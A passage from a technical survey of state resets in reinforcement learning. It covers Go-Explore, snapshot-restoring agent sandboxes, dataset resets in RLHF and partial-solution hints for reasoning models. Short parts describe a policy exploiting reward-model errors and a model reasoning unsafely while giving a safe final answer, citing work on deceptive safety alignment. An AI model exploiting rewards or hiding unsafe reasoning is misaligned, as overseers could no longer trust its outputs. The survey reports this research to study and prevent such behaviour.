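The 2021 paper also tests a simulated robot arm that must put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm gets a positive reward only when the object reaches the correct shelf. Ordinary PPO never received this reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore spent 20 million frames exploring, then trained policies on the routes it found. In 198 of 200 runs, the final policy succeeded more than 98.5% of the time.

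This experiment also gives the most direct evidence of derailment. Ecoffet and colleagues gave PPO a bonus for visiting rarely seen cells, using the same cells as Go-Explore, but it never put the object on the shelf. All 20 runs they examined had discovered how to grip the object, but in 18 the arm gripped it less than a tenth as often as it merely touched it. The bonus for gripping was high, but the policy couldn't repeat the grip reliably.

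### The dispute over restoring the emulator

When Uber announced Go-Explore, other researchers questioned whether it was fair to restore the emulator during training. Most of the methods it was compared with had to play every episode from the beginning and cope with randomness throughout training. Ecoffet and colleagues had also tested the policy only with idle starts for the announcement, and they added sticky actions for the 2019 paper.

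In reply, they distinguish tasks that are random only when the finished policy runs from tasks that are also random during training. Most robot learning starts in a simulator because real trials are slow and can break the robot. They argue that researchers have no principled reason to avoid restoring a simulator that allows it, as long as the final policy is reliable. They propose separate benchmarks for the two kinds of task and claim their 2019 results only for the first.

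Emulator access alone doesn't explain Go-Explore's scores. UCT, a classical planning method that also searches inside the emulator, scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge. It replans from scratch after every move and keeps no lasting record of the states it has visited.

A 2021 version of Go-Explore is a stronger reply because it never restores the emulator. It trains a goal-conditioned policy, which receives a target cell as an extra input and learns to reach it. Distant targets are too hard to reach directly, so the policy follows the saved route one cell at a time, earning a reward of 1 for each target and 3 for the last. It can skip up to nine cells if it finds a shortcut. If it gets stuck, its actions gradually become more random. After arriving, it explores either by taking random actions or by aiming for further cells. The second method discovered about four times as many new cells.

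This version scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, far above the best earlier methods, so the archive is useful even without restoring. But these scores are about 6% and 20% of those with restoring. The version with restoring also used more frames on Montezuma's Revenge, about 20 billion (counting the ten searches behind each policy) compared with 12 billion, and the scores without restoring were still rising. Both versions used game knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how well an archive works with neither restoring nor game knowledge.

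Restoring can also mislead the search. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a busy highway and could take a bridge some distance away. With restoring, the search saves every lucky step between the cars and eventually gets across. This route replaces the one over the bridge in the archive because it is shorter, but no policy can follow it reliably, since the traffic is different each time. A policy that had to repeat the crossing in new traffic would therefore favour the bridge.

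### What counts as the same place

Go-Explore depends heavily on how states are grouped into cells. If cells are too broad, the search treats new states as already visited and stops making progress, and if they are too narrow, the archive fills with near-duplicates.

The 2019 results on Pitfall show both problems. With the same small grey images as for Montezuma's Revenge, the search visited 22 rooms and found no treasure. With 16 shades of grey instead of eight, it reached 30 rooms but ran out of memory. Many places in Pitfall look almost identical but require different actions. With position and room number in the cells, the search visited all 255 rooms. The image-based cells also involved some game-specific tuning, because the image size and number of shades came from a systematic search for good settings.

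In 2021, the algorithm adjusted these settings itself as it explored. It regularly took a sample of recent screens, tried different image sizes and numbers of shades, and kept the combination with the highest value of

H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells that the sample fills, T is the target number, and H measures how evenly the screens are spread over the cells, with a maximum of 1. A perfectly even division into the target number of cells scores 1, and one into twice as many scores 0.71. With this change, Go-Explore scored 6,954 on Pitfall without game knowledge, just above the average human but only about a fifteenth of its score with it.

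The disguised combination lock described earlier is an extreme case because the learner almost never sees the same observation twice. An archive would help only if its cells grouped observations by hidden state, and the learner doesn't know how to do that.

Pitfall was also a problem in the second phase, where the full-length routes from 2019 didn't produce a working policy and Ecoffet and colleagues had to cut them to about half their length. One likely reason is that the policy has to remember which rooms it has passed through, but a reset puts it in the middle of the game without that history.

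### Restarting from the learner's own past

Go-Explore keeps its search separate from policy training. Tavakoli and colleagues combine the two by saving states that the policy reaches during ordinary PPO training and starting some later episodes from them. They tested three ways of choosing a state:

- Choose uniformly from recent states.
- Favour states where the policy's value estimate was most wrong.
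- Choose from the episodes with the highest total reward.

Unlike replaying surprising experiences more often, favouring surprising starting states needs no importance weights.

Restarting from states chosen uniformly or by value error clearly helped a simulated humanoid learn to walk. Uniform choice worked better for the humanoid, while choosing by value error had a slight advantage for a simpler two-legged runner.

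The third method made a much bigger difference when a robot arm had to throw a ball at a target and earned a positive reward only for a hit. All 42 runs with restarts learned to hit the target on just under half of their throws, while 80% of the runs without restarts learned nothing useful. But Tavakoli and colleagues included only the roughly one in ten runs in which the ball had hit the target by chance within the first 50,000 steps. Restarts helped the policy learn from a rare success, but the experiment doesn't show that they help it find the first one.

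Choosing the best episodes can also narrow what the policy practises. If each episode has a different goal, those with easy goals earn the most reward and soon fill the memory. Tavakoli and colleagues limit this by storing each continuation under its original episode and capping how many each episode can have.

### Archives for language-model agents

Random actions explore poorly when an action is a sentence or a command. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses GPT-4 for all three decisions in the search: which archived state to return to, which actions to try there, and which new states to keep. The prompt describes the archive in words, so nobody has to define cells or weights. The method restores saved states, as the original search does, and doesn't train the model.

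The table gives success rates when simpler rules replace GPT-4's decisions. The tasks are combining four numbers to make 24, placing one object next to another in a grid world, and following a recipe in a text game.

| Rule in place of GPT-4's decision | Game of 24 | Grid world | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Return to a random archived state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Keep every new state | 93% | 64% | 64% |
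| Take random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| All three | 61% | 4% | 0% |

Choosing good actions mattered most in every task. Choosing the right state to return to mattered much more in the two longer tasks than in the Game of 24, which takes only three moves. A version of the original Go-Explore with visit counts had success rates of 38%, 4% and 0% on the three tasks. However, it had only 150 steps in the Game of 24 and 250 in the grid world, whereas the Atari searches ran for a billion frames or more.

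An archive of separate states doesn't record why earlier attempts got stuck. In *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, Kim and Hwang (2025) therefore also keep the five best complete attempts. A language model reads these attempts to look for bottlenecks where several failed, and favours archived states near those points. It then makes three attempts from the chosen state, comparing the results as it goes.

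With 1,000 steps per game, Kim and Hwang's method scored higher than Intelligent Go-Explore in seven of ten text adventures, tied in one and scored lower in two. In Zork I, it scored 73 and Intelligent Go-Explore scored 44. XTX, an earlier method in the Go-Explore family that trains its policies by reinforcement learning, scored 103 but used 800,000 steps. Kim and Hwang ran each game only three times, and in some games the scores varied widely between runs.

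### Restoring a website or a computer

Kim and Hwang's method returns to a state by replaying the saved actions, which works if the game responds the same way each time. Websites are less predictable, but *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) also uses replay. It starts again from the first page rather than using the browser's back button, which can lose typed text and the scroll position. *WebOperator* (2025) shortens the replay by jumping to a saved checkpoint, such as a page it can reload, and replays the remaining actions in a separate browser tab. It switches the main browser to the new state only if every page matches its earlier snapshot. Neither web method can undo an action with lasting effects outside the browser, such as sending an email.

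When a language model writes software, the state to restore includes files, installed packages and running programs. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that the files and the memory of running programs have to be restored to the same moment. Restoring only the files may leave a running program relying on file contents that no longer exist, while restoring only the memory may leave it with files that have changed since that memory was saved.

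In the DeltaBox tests, copying files and replaying earlier actions took 14.2 seconds per return, about half of it for the replay. Two existing systems that save a whole virtual machine took about a second to save it and 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to restore it. DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, on average about 12% of memory and 0.005% of the files per step. It restores a state in about 2 milliseconds and saves one in 11 milliseconds, while the language model writes its next action. It can also start up to 64 attempts from one saved state, which is useful for reinforcement learning.

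*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the disk and the conversation after every turn, but not process memory. It can leave memory out because the agent, a language model that uses tools, must finish every command before its next turn and can't keep programs running in the background, so nothing else lasts between turns. Snapshots therefore use few resources, but the system can't handle tasks where the agent has to leave a server running.

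When an attempt fails, the same model reads the record and the test results, chooses a turn to go back to, and writes a different next step. It then continues from there without further guidance. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, this method raised the share of tasks solved by Claude Sonnet 5 from 46.9% with a single attempt to 82.3%. With each model tested, the method also solved more tasks than four independent attempts, using roughly a third to a half as many tokens. But the independent attempts don't see the test results, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of restoring states from the benefit of seeing those results.

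Liu and colleagues also used SPROUT to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. Each training group contains two attempts from the beginning and three continuations of each. If both initial attempts fail, the continuations start with a corrected step. This makes the group more likely to contain a success, and so to avoid the zero update that GRPO gives when every attempt fails. The test feedback is not in the model's input when it is trained on these attempts.

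| Tasks solved | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

Ordinary GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, while SPROUT improved it on all three and took 39.5% less time per training step. The corrected steps use test feedback that ordinary GRPO does not, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information rather than the resets.

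## Resetting to dataset states in learning from human feedback

In most of the tasks so far, a program could check for success, such as a higher score, a ring on a peg or passing tests. No simple program can check whether a summary is good or an answer is helpful, so trainers often learn the reward from people's preferences. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), requires a dataset of complete answers, and every partial answer in it is a state to which a trainer can reset the model.

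### Preferences, reward models and the KL penalty

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model, and optimizing a policy while keeping it close to a reference model. In the first part, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, which is often easier and more reliable than scoring each answer.

The reward model is a network that gives every answer a number r. Trainers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

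probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 0 = 1 / (1 + exp(r₀ − r₁))

If answer 1 leads by one point, people prefer it 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

The policy usually starts as a copy of a supervised fine-tuned model, π_SFT, which has learned to imitate example answers. PPO then trains it to increase

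r(answer) − λ × log(π(answer) / π_SFT(answer))

The second term is the KL penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π_SFT. With λ = 0.05, an answer that has become 100 times as probable loses 0.23 points. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on answers like those in its dataset. Its scores can be badly wrong on very different answers, and without the penalty the policy would learn to exploit these errors.

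Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular alternative that trains the policy directly on the preference data, without reinforcement learning (*KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, 2025).

Ordinary RLHF stops using the preference dataset once the reward model is fitted. PPO then starts every episode from a bare prompt, so the policy has to find good answers by its own sampling, even though the dataset contains many partial answers that people liked. Resets can make use of these partial answers by starting episodes from them.

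### A guide model writes the opening

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the idea, PPO++, which needs no stored answers. In a share β of the episodes, a second model, the guide, writes the first part of an answer and the policy completes it. The policy writes the answer from the start in the remaining episodes. PPO updates the policy using the reward for the whole answer.

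The justification comes from conservative policy iteration. If β is 1/2 and no action offers more than an average advantage of ε over the states visited in training, the policy's loss compared with an optimal policy is at most of the order of

H² × ε × the largest ratio of the optimal policy's visits to the guide's visits

The guide can therefore be mediocre if it visits the right states, as in jump-start training. However, H² is 2,500 for a 50-token answer, so this bound is as impractical as CPI's.

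In the experiments, the guide was the fine-tuned model, so PPO++ had no more information than ordinary PPO. The three tasks were continuing film reviews in a positive tone, writing a sentence containing given words, and summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The guide wrote the opening in 20% of episodes for the first two tasks and 60% for the third. The win rate for summaries is how often another model, Llama 2, preferred the output to a human-chosen summary. In the last row, the trained model wrote eight summaries and the reward model picked one.

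| Task and measure | Fine-tuned model | PPO | PPO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive tone (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sentences, CIDEr-D score | 14.32 | 16.91 | 16.94 |
| Reddit summaries, win rate | 44.3% | 54.3% | 55.0% |
| Reddit summaries, best of eight, win rate | 47.6% | 57.5% | 60.3% |

Most of these differences between PPO and PPO++ are tiny. The summarization results come from a single training run, and a gap of 0.8 points on a test set of about 6,500 posts could easily be due to chance. The judge was also not very sensitive. The model's win rate was 44.1% before fine-tuning and almost the same afterwards, although the reward model scored the two versions very differently.

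Chang and colleagues also tried the reverse, where the policy writes the opening and the guide finishes. The policy then learns which tokens lead to a good answer if the guide takes over, so the guide's skill limits what the policy can learn. On the summaries, this gave a win rate of 49.0%, higher than the guide's but lower than PPO's.

They argue that PPO++ can never do worse than PPO because some episodes still start from the usual initial states. No theorem supports this, and Kakade and Langford had already pointed out that an update can't always improve performance from both sets of starting states.

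### Dataset Reset Policy Optimization

A year later, an overlapping group replaced the guide with stored text. Their method, Dataset Reset Policy Optimization (DR-PO), takes two datasets. One contains M pairs of answers with human preferences, and the other contains N answers without labels, which are much cheaper to collect. Chang and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Fit a reward model to the labelled pairs, and start the policy as a copy of π_SFT.
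2. Pick a random unlabelled answer and a random position in it.
3. Feed the prompt and the answer up to that position to the current policy, and let it write the rest.
4. Record the reward model's score and, for each new token, the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by that of π_SFT.
5. After collecting a batch of these roll-outs, update the policy and return to step 2.

Only the second and third steps differ from ordinary RLHF. Reading an opening from a dataset takes less computation than having a guide write it, as PPO++ does.

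The theory uses natural policy gradient for the update. A regression on the roll-outs first estimates Q(s, a), the average final reward after adding token a to the text s. The new policy is then

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_SFT(a | s)^(ηλ/(1+ηλ)) × π(a | s)^(1/(1+ηλ)) × exp(ηQ(s, a)/(1+ηλ))

where η is the step size. The first two factors form a weighted geometric average of the original and current policies, and the third favours tokens with high values.

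Suppose π_SFT gives two tokens equal probability, their values are 1 and 0, and η and λ are both 1. The first update raises the better token's probability to 62%, the second raises it to 68%, and further updates bring it toward 73%. It goes no higher because the KL penalty limits the ratio between the two probabilities to exp(1/λ) times its original value. With λ = 0.1, the better token's probability would end up above 99.99%.

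This formula adjusts every possible text separately, which a neural network can't do. Chang and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with PPO, which they regard as an approximation of the same update.

### What the guarantee requires

DR-PO's main theorem compares the final policy with any chosen comparison policy π*, which doesn't have to be optimal. With high probability, the loss in true reward is at most

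(√C_TR + √C_SFT) × ε_reward

\+ 2H√C_ST × ε_value

\+ 2H^(3/2) × r_max × log C_ST / √T + λH log C_ST

Here T is the number of updates and r_max is the highest possible reward. The three lines are the error of the reward model, the error of the value estimates, and the error left by the optimization.

The reward error, ε_reward, is proportional to κ/√M, so halving it takes four times as many labelled pairs. The factor κ grows with the range of rewards because one-sided preferences give little information about the size of the reward gap. People prefer an answer 99.3% of the time if it leads by five points and 99.8% if it leads by six, so telling the two cases apart takes many comparisons. When rewards range up to 1, κ is about 5, and when they range up to 10, it is about 22,000. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) attempts to remove this exponential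 dependence on the reward range by collecting new preferences during training. Checking answers with a program would remove the reward error altogether, as in PrefixRL, where Setlur and colleagues build on DR-PO.

Two coverage constants multiply the reward error. One of them, C_TR, is the largest ratio, over all complete answers, of the probability under π* to the probability under π_SFT. It has to be finite because people compare complete answers. If the dataset contains only poor answers, the reward model may not score a good one highly.

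C_TR is small for some useful policies. If a policy samples 16 answers from π_SFT and keeps the one with the highest true reward, no answer becomes more than 16 times as probable, so C_TR is at most 16. By the theorem, DR-PO can then match this policy, given enough data, while generating only one answer. But if π* doubles the probability of every token in some 53-token answer, C_TR is at least 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15.

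C_SFT covers the policies that might arise during training, and it is much more demanding. It is the largest such ratio for any policy whose KL divergence from π_SFT stays below T·r_max/λ at every token. For answers of 53 tokens, with r_max = 1, log C_ST = 1 and a target loss of 0.1, the values of T and λ that Chang and colleagues recommend allow a divergence of about 850 billion at each token. This limit rules out hardly any policies, so C_SFT has to cover practically every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C_SFT is at least 10^249, which makes the guarantee useless.

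The appendix contains a version of the theorem that can avoid this problem. It replaces the ratios with measures of how much larger the reward model's errors can be on a policy's answers than on π_SFT's. These measures stay small if the reward model generalizes well, but a trainer can't determine from the theory whether a given model does.

The second line depends on the resets. The regression fits values in states that π_SFT reaches, but the proof uses values in states that π* reaches. C_ST is the largest ratio between the two policies' visits to any state and next token. For text, C_ST equals C_TR, because the last state together with the last token is the complete answer. C_ST stays the same throughout training because the dataset doesn't change. If the policy learned only from its own openings, coverage could get worse as the policy changed.

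The value error, ε_value, falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of unlabelled answers, but the main text understates how large N must be. The proof splits the answers into T batches, one for each update, so each regression uses only N/T of them. Since T has to grow like 1/ε² for a total loss of ε, N has to grow like 1/ε⁴ instead of the stated 1/ε².

In the third line, more updates and a weaker KL penalty both reduce the loss. They also let the policy drift further from π_SFT, which increases C_SFT and with it the reward error. The theorem therefore describes a tradeoff between optimizing too little and relying too much on the reward model.

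The theorem also assumes that the regression can represent the correct value function for every policy that arises in training. It doesn't show that resets are necessary, because Chang and colleagues prove no lower bound for training from bare prompts.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

The main experiment used the TL;DR dataset and Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the model for one pass over human-written reference summaries and trained a reward model of the same size on the preference pairs. PPO and DR-PO then ran with the same settings except for their starting states.

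GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human references for 600 test posts. The table gives averages over three training runs. ROUGE-L measures how much wording a summary shares with the reference.

| Method | Win rate | Reward score | KL divergence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 31.6% | −0.51 | – | 24.9 |
| DPO | 52.6% | – | 37.3 | 22.1 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 1.17 | 16.3 | 25.0 |
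| DR-PO | 70.2% | 1.52 | 16.8 | 25.1 |

DR-PO leads PPO by 7.9 points, well above the roughly two-point variation between runs. The lead also doesn't come from drifting further from the fine-tuned model. At the KL coefficient of 0.05 used in training, the extra divergence adds about 0.03 points to the penalty, while the reward score rises by 0.35. DR-PO's summaries did not share noticeably more wording with the references than PPO's did, even though its training episodes started from parts of such references.

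A second experiment varied the share of episodes that started from a reset. A share of 0% is ordinary PPO.

| Share of resets | Win rate | Reward score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.7% | 1.14 | 15.1 |
| 25% | 61.7% | 1.28 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 66.5% | 1.28 | 15.6 |
| 75% | 64.3% | 1.25 | 14.3 |
| 100% | 68.5% | 1.47 | 16.7 |

These figures come from one run per share. With 600 test posts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the dip at 75% and the gain at 25% may be noise. The difference between no resets and all resets is large enough to take seriously.

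The policy reset in 100% of episodes did best at writing whole summaries from the prompt alone, which is surprising because reinforcement learning gave it almost no practice at starting them. The published reset code always supplies at least one token of the reference, unless the reference is shorter than two tokens. But the policy had already learned to start summaries during fine-tuning, and the KL penalty discouraged large departures from what it had learned. Resetting in every episode would be riskier for a task the model can't yet begin properly. The theory uses a more cautious scheme, drawing reset positions from the whole answer, including the very beginning.

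### News articles and dialogue

Training on parts of Reddit summaries might have made the policy too specialized, so Chang and colleagues had the same policies summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training. GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summaries to the human references 12.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for PPO and 6.0% for DPO. A model fine-tuned on news summaries reached 10.5%. DR-PO's advantage thus carried over to news, although GPT-4 still preferred the human summaries in most cases.

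The last experiment used the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data, in which a model has to reply to a dialogue. DR-PO had a higher average win rate than PPO, DPO and the fine-tuned model at all three model sizes tested (125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters). PPO and DR-PO improved more from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters than DPO and the fine-tuned model did. Chang and colleagues report these results, from three runs, only in a plot.

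### How far the experiments test the idea

In the theorem, the unlabelled answers that DR-PO resets to are samples from π_SFT, but in the summary experiment they are human references, which GPT-4 preferred to the fine-tuned model's summaries 68% of the time. DR-PO therefore started from better text than the fine-tuned model could usually write, while PPO used the references only indirectly, through fine-tuning. Resetting to the fine-tuned model's own summaries would have shown how much of the gain came from resets in general and how much from good human openings. PPO++ did something similar and gained less than one point, but with a different model and judge and fewer resets.

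The references used for resets also come from a separate part of the TL;DR data, not from the preference pairs used to train the reward model and DPO. The experiment therefore shows that demonstrations can supply useful starting states, but it doesn't directly test the original proposal to reuse the preference data.

Another weakness is that the main comparison has no human ratings. GPT-4 judged accuracy, coverage and coherence instead, using a single prompt. The reward model was also rather weak, and matched human preferences on only 66% of held-out pairs. DR-PO does better on both the reward score and GPT-4's judgments, which is somewhat reassuring because GPT-4's judgments were not used in training.

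Finally, the summaries were at most 53 tokens long, and the model could often find most of a good summary in the post. Two of the three DR-PO summaries in the appendix repeat the post's title almost word for word. PPO already receives a useful reward in every episode of such a task, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems where nearly every attempt fails.

No one appears to have independently replicated these results. The most closely related later work, partly by the same researchers, favours a different source of starting states.

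### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, the state includes the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies. Trainers often take conversations from a dataset and train the model only on the last reply. The model is then trained on conversations in which another assistant wrote the earlier replies, although in use it will have written them itself.

In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) reset to the model's own conversations instead. Their method, REFUEL, treats a whole reply as one action. The current policy talks to a simulated user, and the trainer then returns to a random turn, where the policy writes a different reply and the conversation continues to the end. Since the two conversations are identical up to that turn, the difference between their final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the two replies.

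The update is a regression. It fits the new policy so that

(1/η) × [change in log-probability of reply 1 − change in log-probability of reply 2] ≈ reward 1 − reward 2

If the conversations score 0.8 and 0.5 and η is 1, the ratio of the first reply's probability to the second's should grow by a factor of exp(0.3), or about 1.35. The method needs no separate network to estimate values.

The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model acting as the user. The table compares four versions that use the same kind of update. It gives their win rates against the original model over 500 conversations, as judged by GPT-4.

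| Earlier turns come from | Turns trained | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Last | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Current policy | Last | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Dataset | Any | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Current policy (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

Training on dataset histories gave better first replies, while training on the policy's own histories gave better fifth replies. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation, because a first reply has no earlier replies to continue. But their claim that training on the policy's own histories is always better is too strong. With RLOO, another update method, training any turn on dataset histories averaged 50.2%, compared with 48.0% for training the last turn on the policy's own histories.

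In a second test, the user's questions came from existing conversations and didn't depend on the replies. REFUEL had a win rate of 82.8% on the Helpful and Harmless data, compared with 78.6% for training any turn on dataset histories. On UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks, the figures were 79.6% and 34.4%. The mismatch in histories probably can't explain all of that gap, since training only the last turn on dataset histories reached 70.4%.

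REFUEL's guarantee has a matching weakness, because its coverage constants compare π* with the policies that arise during training and are infinite if those policies never reach a state that π* visits. Gao and colleagues rely on the pretrained model to reach enough good states from the start, and note that a trainer could also add dataset states.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between whether a model reaches useful prefixes and whether it gives good next tokens enough probability once it is there. This helps explain why DR-PO and REFUEL favour different states. Dataset resets start the model at useful prefixes, so training can work on the next-token probabilities. Reaching useful prefixes is a small problem for a fine-tuned model writing a 53-token summary, but in the fifth turn of a conversation, the model's own earlier replies determine which states it reaches.

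### Starting from flawed reasoning

DR-PO has the policy continue from good openings, but Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use bad ones in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They had noticed that reasoning models tend to follow whatever reasoning they are given. An 8-billion-parameter model answered 58% of harmful requests safely. This fell to 45% when the first 200 words of its reasoning came from a less safe model, and rose to 71% when they came from a safer one.

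Their method, RECAP, turns this into a training task. For harmful requests, the supplied reasoning comes from a model that tends to comply, and for harmless requests that sound dangerous, it comes from a model that refuses too readily. The policy earns a high reward only if it abandons this reasoning and reaches a good answer. The update is a variant of GRPO and leaves out the supplied tokens.

The training data consisted of 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones and 3,000 mathematics problems, which never had a prefix. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs. "Ordinary training" uses the same data and update but no prefixes.

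| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, safe answers | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same requests after unsafe reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak), safe answers | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Harmless requests (XSTest), helpfulness score | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

Only the second test supplies the model with reasoning, so most of these gains carried over to ordinary starts, where the model writes all of its own. On disguised requests, RECAP did worse than ordinary training at first but better later. It also did slightly better on the mathematics tests.

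Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests that came with a prefix. Every share from 25% to 100% gave safer answers than using no prefixes, but safety peaked at an intermediate share, and they chose 50% as the best balance between safety and helpfulness. When all the harmful requests had prefixes, the model didn't learn to begin safe reasoning by itself. Prefixes of 100 to 500 words worked well, but 700 words was too long.

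This differs from DR-PO, which did best with resets in every episode. A likely reason is that the summary model could already begin a summary, while the reasoning model still had to learn how to begin its reasoning safely.

Good prefixes have also hurt training. When Peng and colleagues supplied safe reasoning as the prefix, the model ended up less safe than with no prefixes. It could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given, so training taught it little. Safe reasoning may already settle the answer, while a model given half a summary still has to write the rest.

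RECAP's reward depends only on the final answer, so a model could keep reasoning unsafely and still earn the reward by giving a safe final answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also adds flawed prefixes to half of its training data, but its reward depends on both the final answer and the reasoning that the model writes after the prefix.

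## Revealing part of a solution to make hard problems learnable

A model that writes short summaries earns a useful reward in every episode, but a model's attempts at a hard mathematics problem may all be wrong, in which case GRPO's update is zero. If the trainer supplies the beginning of a correct solution, the model has less left to solve and succeeds more often, so the trainer can control the difficulty by changing how much it supplies. The trainer has to decide how much of each solution to reveal and how to get the model to eventually solve problems without that help.

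### How success depends on the length revealed

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) considers a solution of n steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p. The model completes the whole solution with probability p^n, which is 0.6% for ten steps and p = 0.6. Revealing the first five steps raises this to 7.8%, revealing eight raises it to 36%, and revealing nine raises it to 60%. Once the model has learned the last step, the trainer can hide one more, as in the combination lock.

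Li, Lin and colleagues (*QuestA*, 2025) make a similar argument for a solution in two halves. If the model writes each half correctly once in 1,000 attempts, it solves the whole problem once in a million, and a hint that covers the first half improves this to once in 1,000. They also prove that a model can learn to solve the problem without the hint from about 1,000 samples. But their proof applies the successes found with the hint directly to the policy for the question without it, so it assumes that what the model learns with the hint transfers, which experiments have to establish.

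Real solutions don't divide into equal steps. Li and colleagues measured the effect of revealing part of a solution on about 26,000 problems. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B attempted each problem eight times, with different shares of a written solution added to the question.

| Share revealed | Problems never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,812 | 15,838 | 6,391 | 57% |
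| 10% | 3,589 | 15,946 | 6,506 | 58% |
| 25% | 3,155 | 15,727 | 7,159 | 61% |
| 50% | 143 | 8,157 | 17,741 | 90% |

Revealing the first quarter of a solution made little difference, but adding the second quarter made a large difference. One example problem asks for all possible values of f(1000), where f is a function on the positive integers that satisfies a complicated equation. The revealed part states that f leaves odd numbers unchanged and either leaves an even number unchanged or swaps it with another even number. The model has little left to do except conclude that f(1000) can be any even number.

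Revealing half the solution also left GRPO with fewer problems to learn from. GRPO needs both right and wrong attempts at a problem for an update, and the share of problems with both fell from 61% to 31% because the model now solved most problems every time.

A longer prefix can make a problem harder. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) reports that the success rate fell in about 6% of comparisons between one prefix length and the next longer one, mostly with long prefixes unlike the model's own writing. Some of these drops are probably due to chance, since the initial measurements used only four attempts per problem at each length.

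### Why a group learns most near 50%

Since the update vanishes at both extremes, it makes sense to aim for the middle. With GRPO's advantages of 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure, the average squared advantage in a group with success rate p is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The table gives its value for groups of eight attempts. The last column shows the number of pairs of one right and one wrong attempt that the update can contrast.

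| Successes | p | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | p(1 − p) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.109 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.188 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0.188 | 12 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The peak is broad, so the trainer doesn't have to hit a 50% success rate exactly. A group with two or six successes out of eight still has 75% of the maximum variance. But a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a variance of 0.001, 250 times smaller than at 50%.

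The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage 1 in every mixed group. The total positive advantage still peaks at a 50% success rate, but less sharply. With one success in eight, the total is 66% of its maximum, compared with 44% without the division. Beliaev leaves out the division because it gives rare successes very large advantages.

Beliaev acknowledges that this doesn't prove 50% is the best target, because a large update isn't necessarily useful. A model that succeeds half the time on the last few lines of a solution learns nothing directly about how to begin it. In Beliaev's tests of seven targets, final accuracy was 41.9% with a target of 12.5%, 48.2% with 50% and 43.8% with 87.5%. Targets between 37.5% and 62.5% gave results within the margin of error, which was about three points.

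### Fixed cut points

In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the same number of starting points for every problem. Their method, R3, cuts each correct demonstration at five or six places, at line breaks if there are any, and trains the model with PPO to finish from each cut. The reward depends on the final answer, though in mathematics a wrong answer still earns a small reward if it is a number.

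They first tried the backward order used for Montezuma's Revenge. Performance dropped sharply whenever training moved to an earlier starting point, so they mixed all the starting points from the beginning of training. The table gives accuracy for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems, and the eight tasks also cover logic, inference and reading comprehension.

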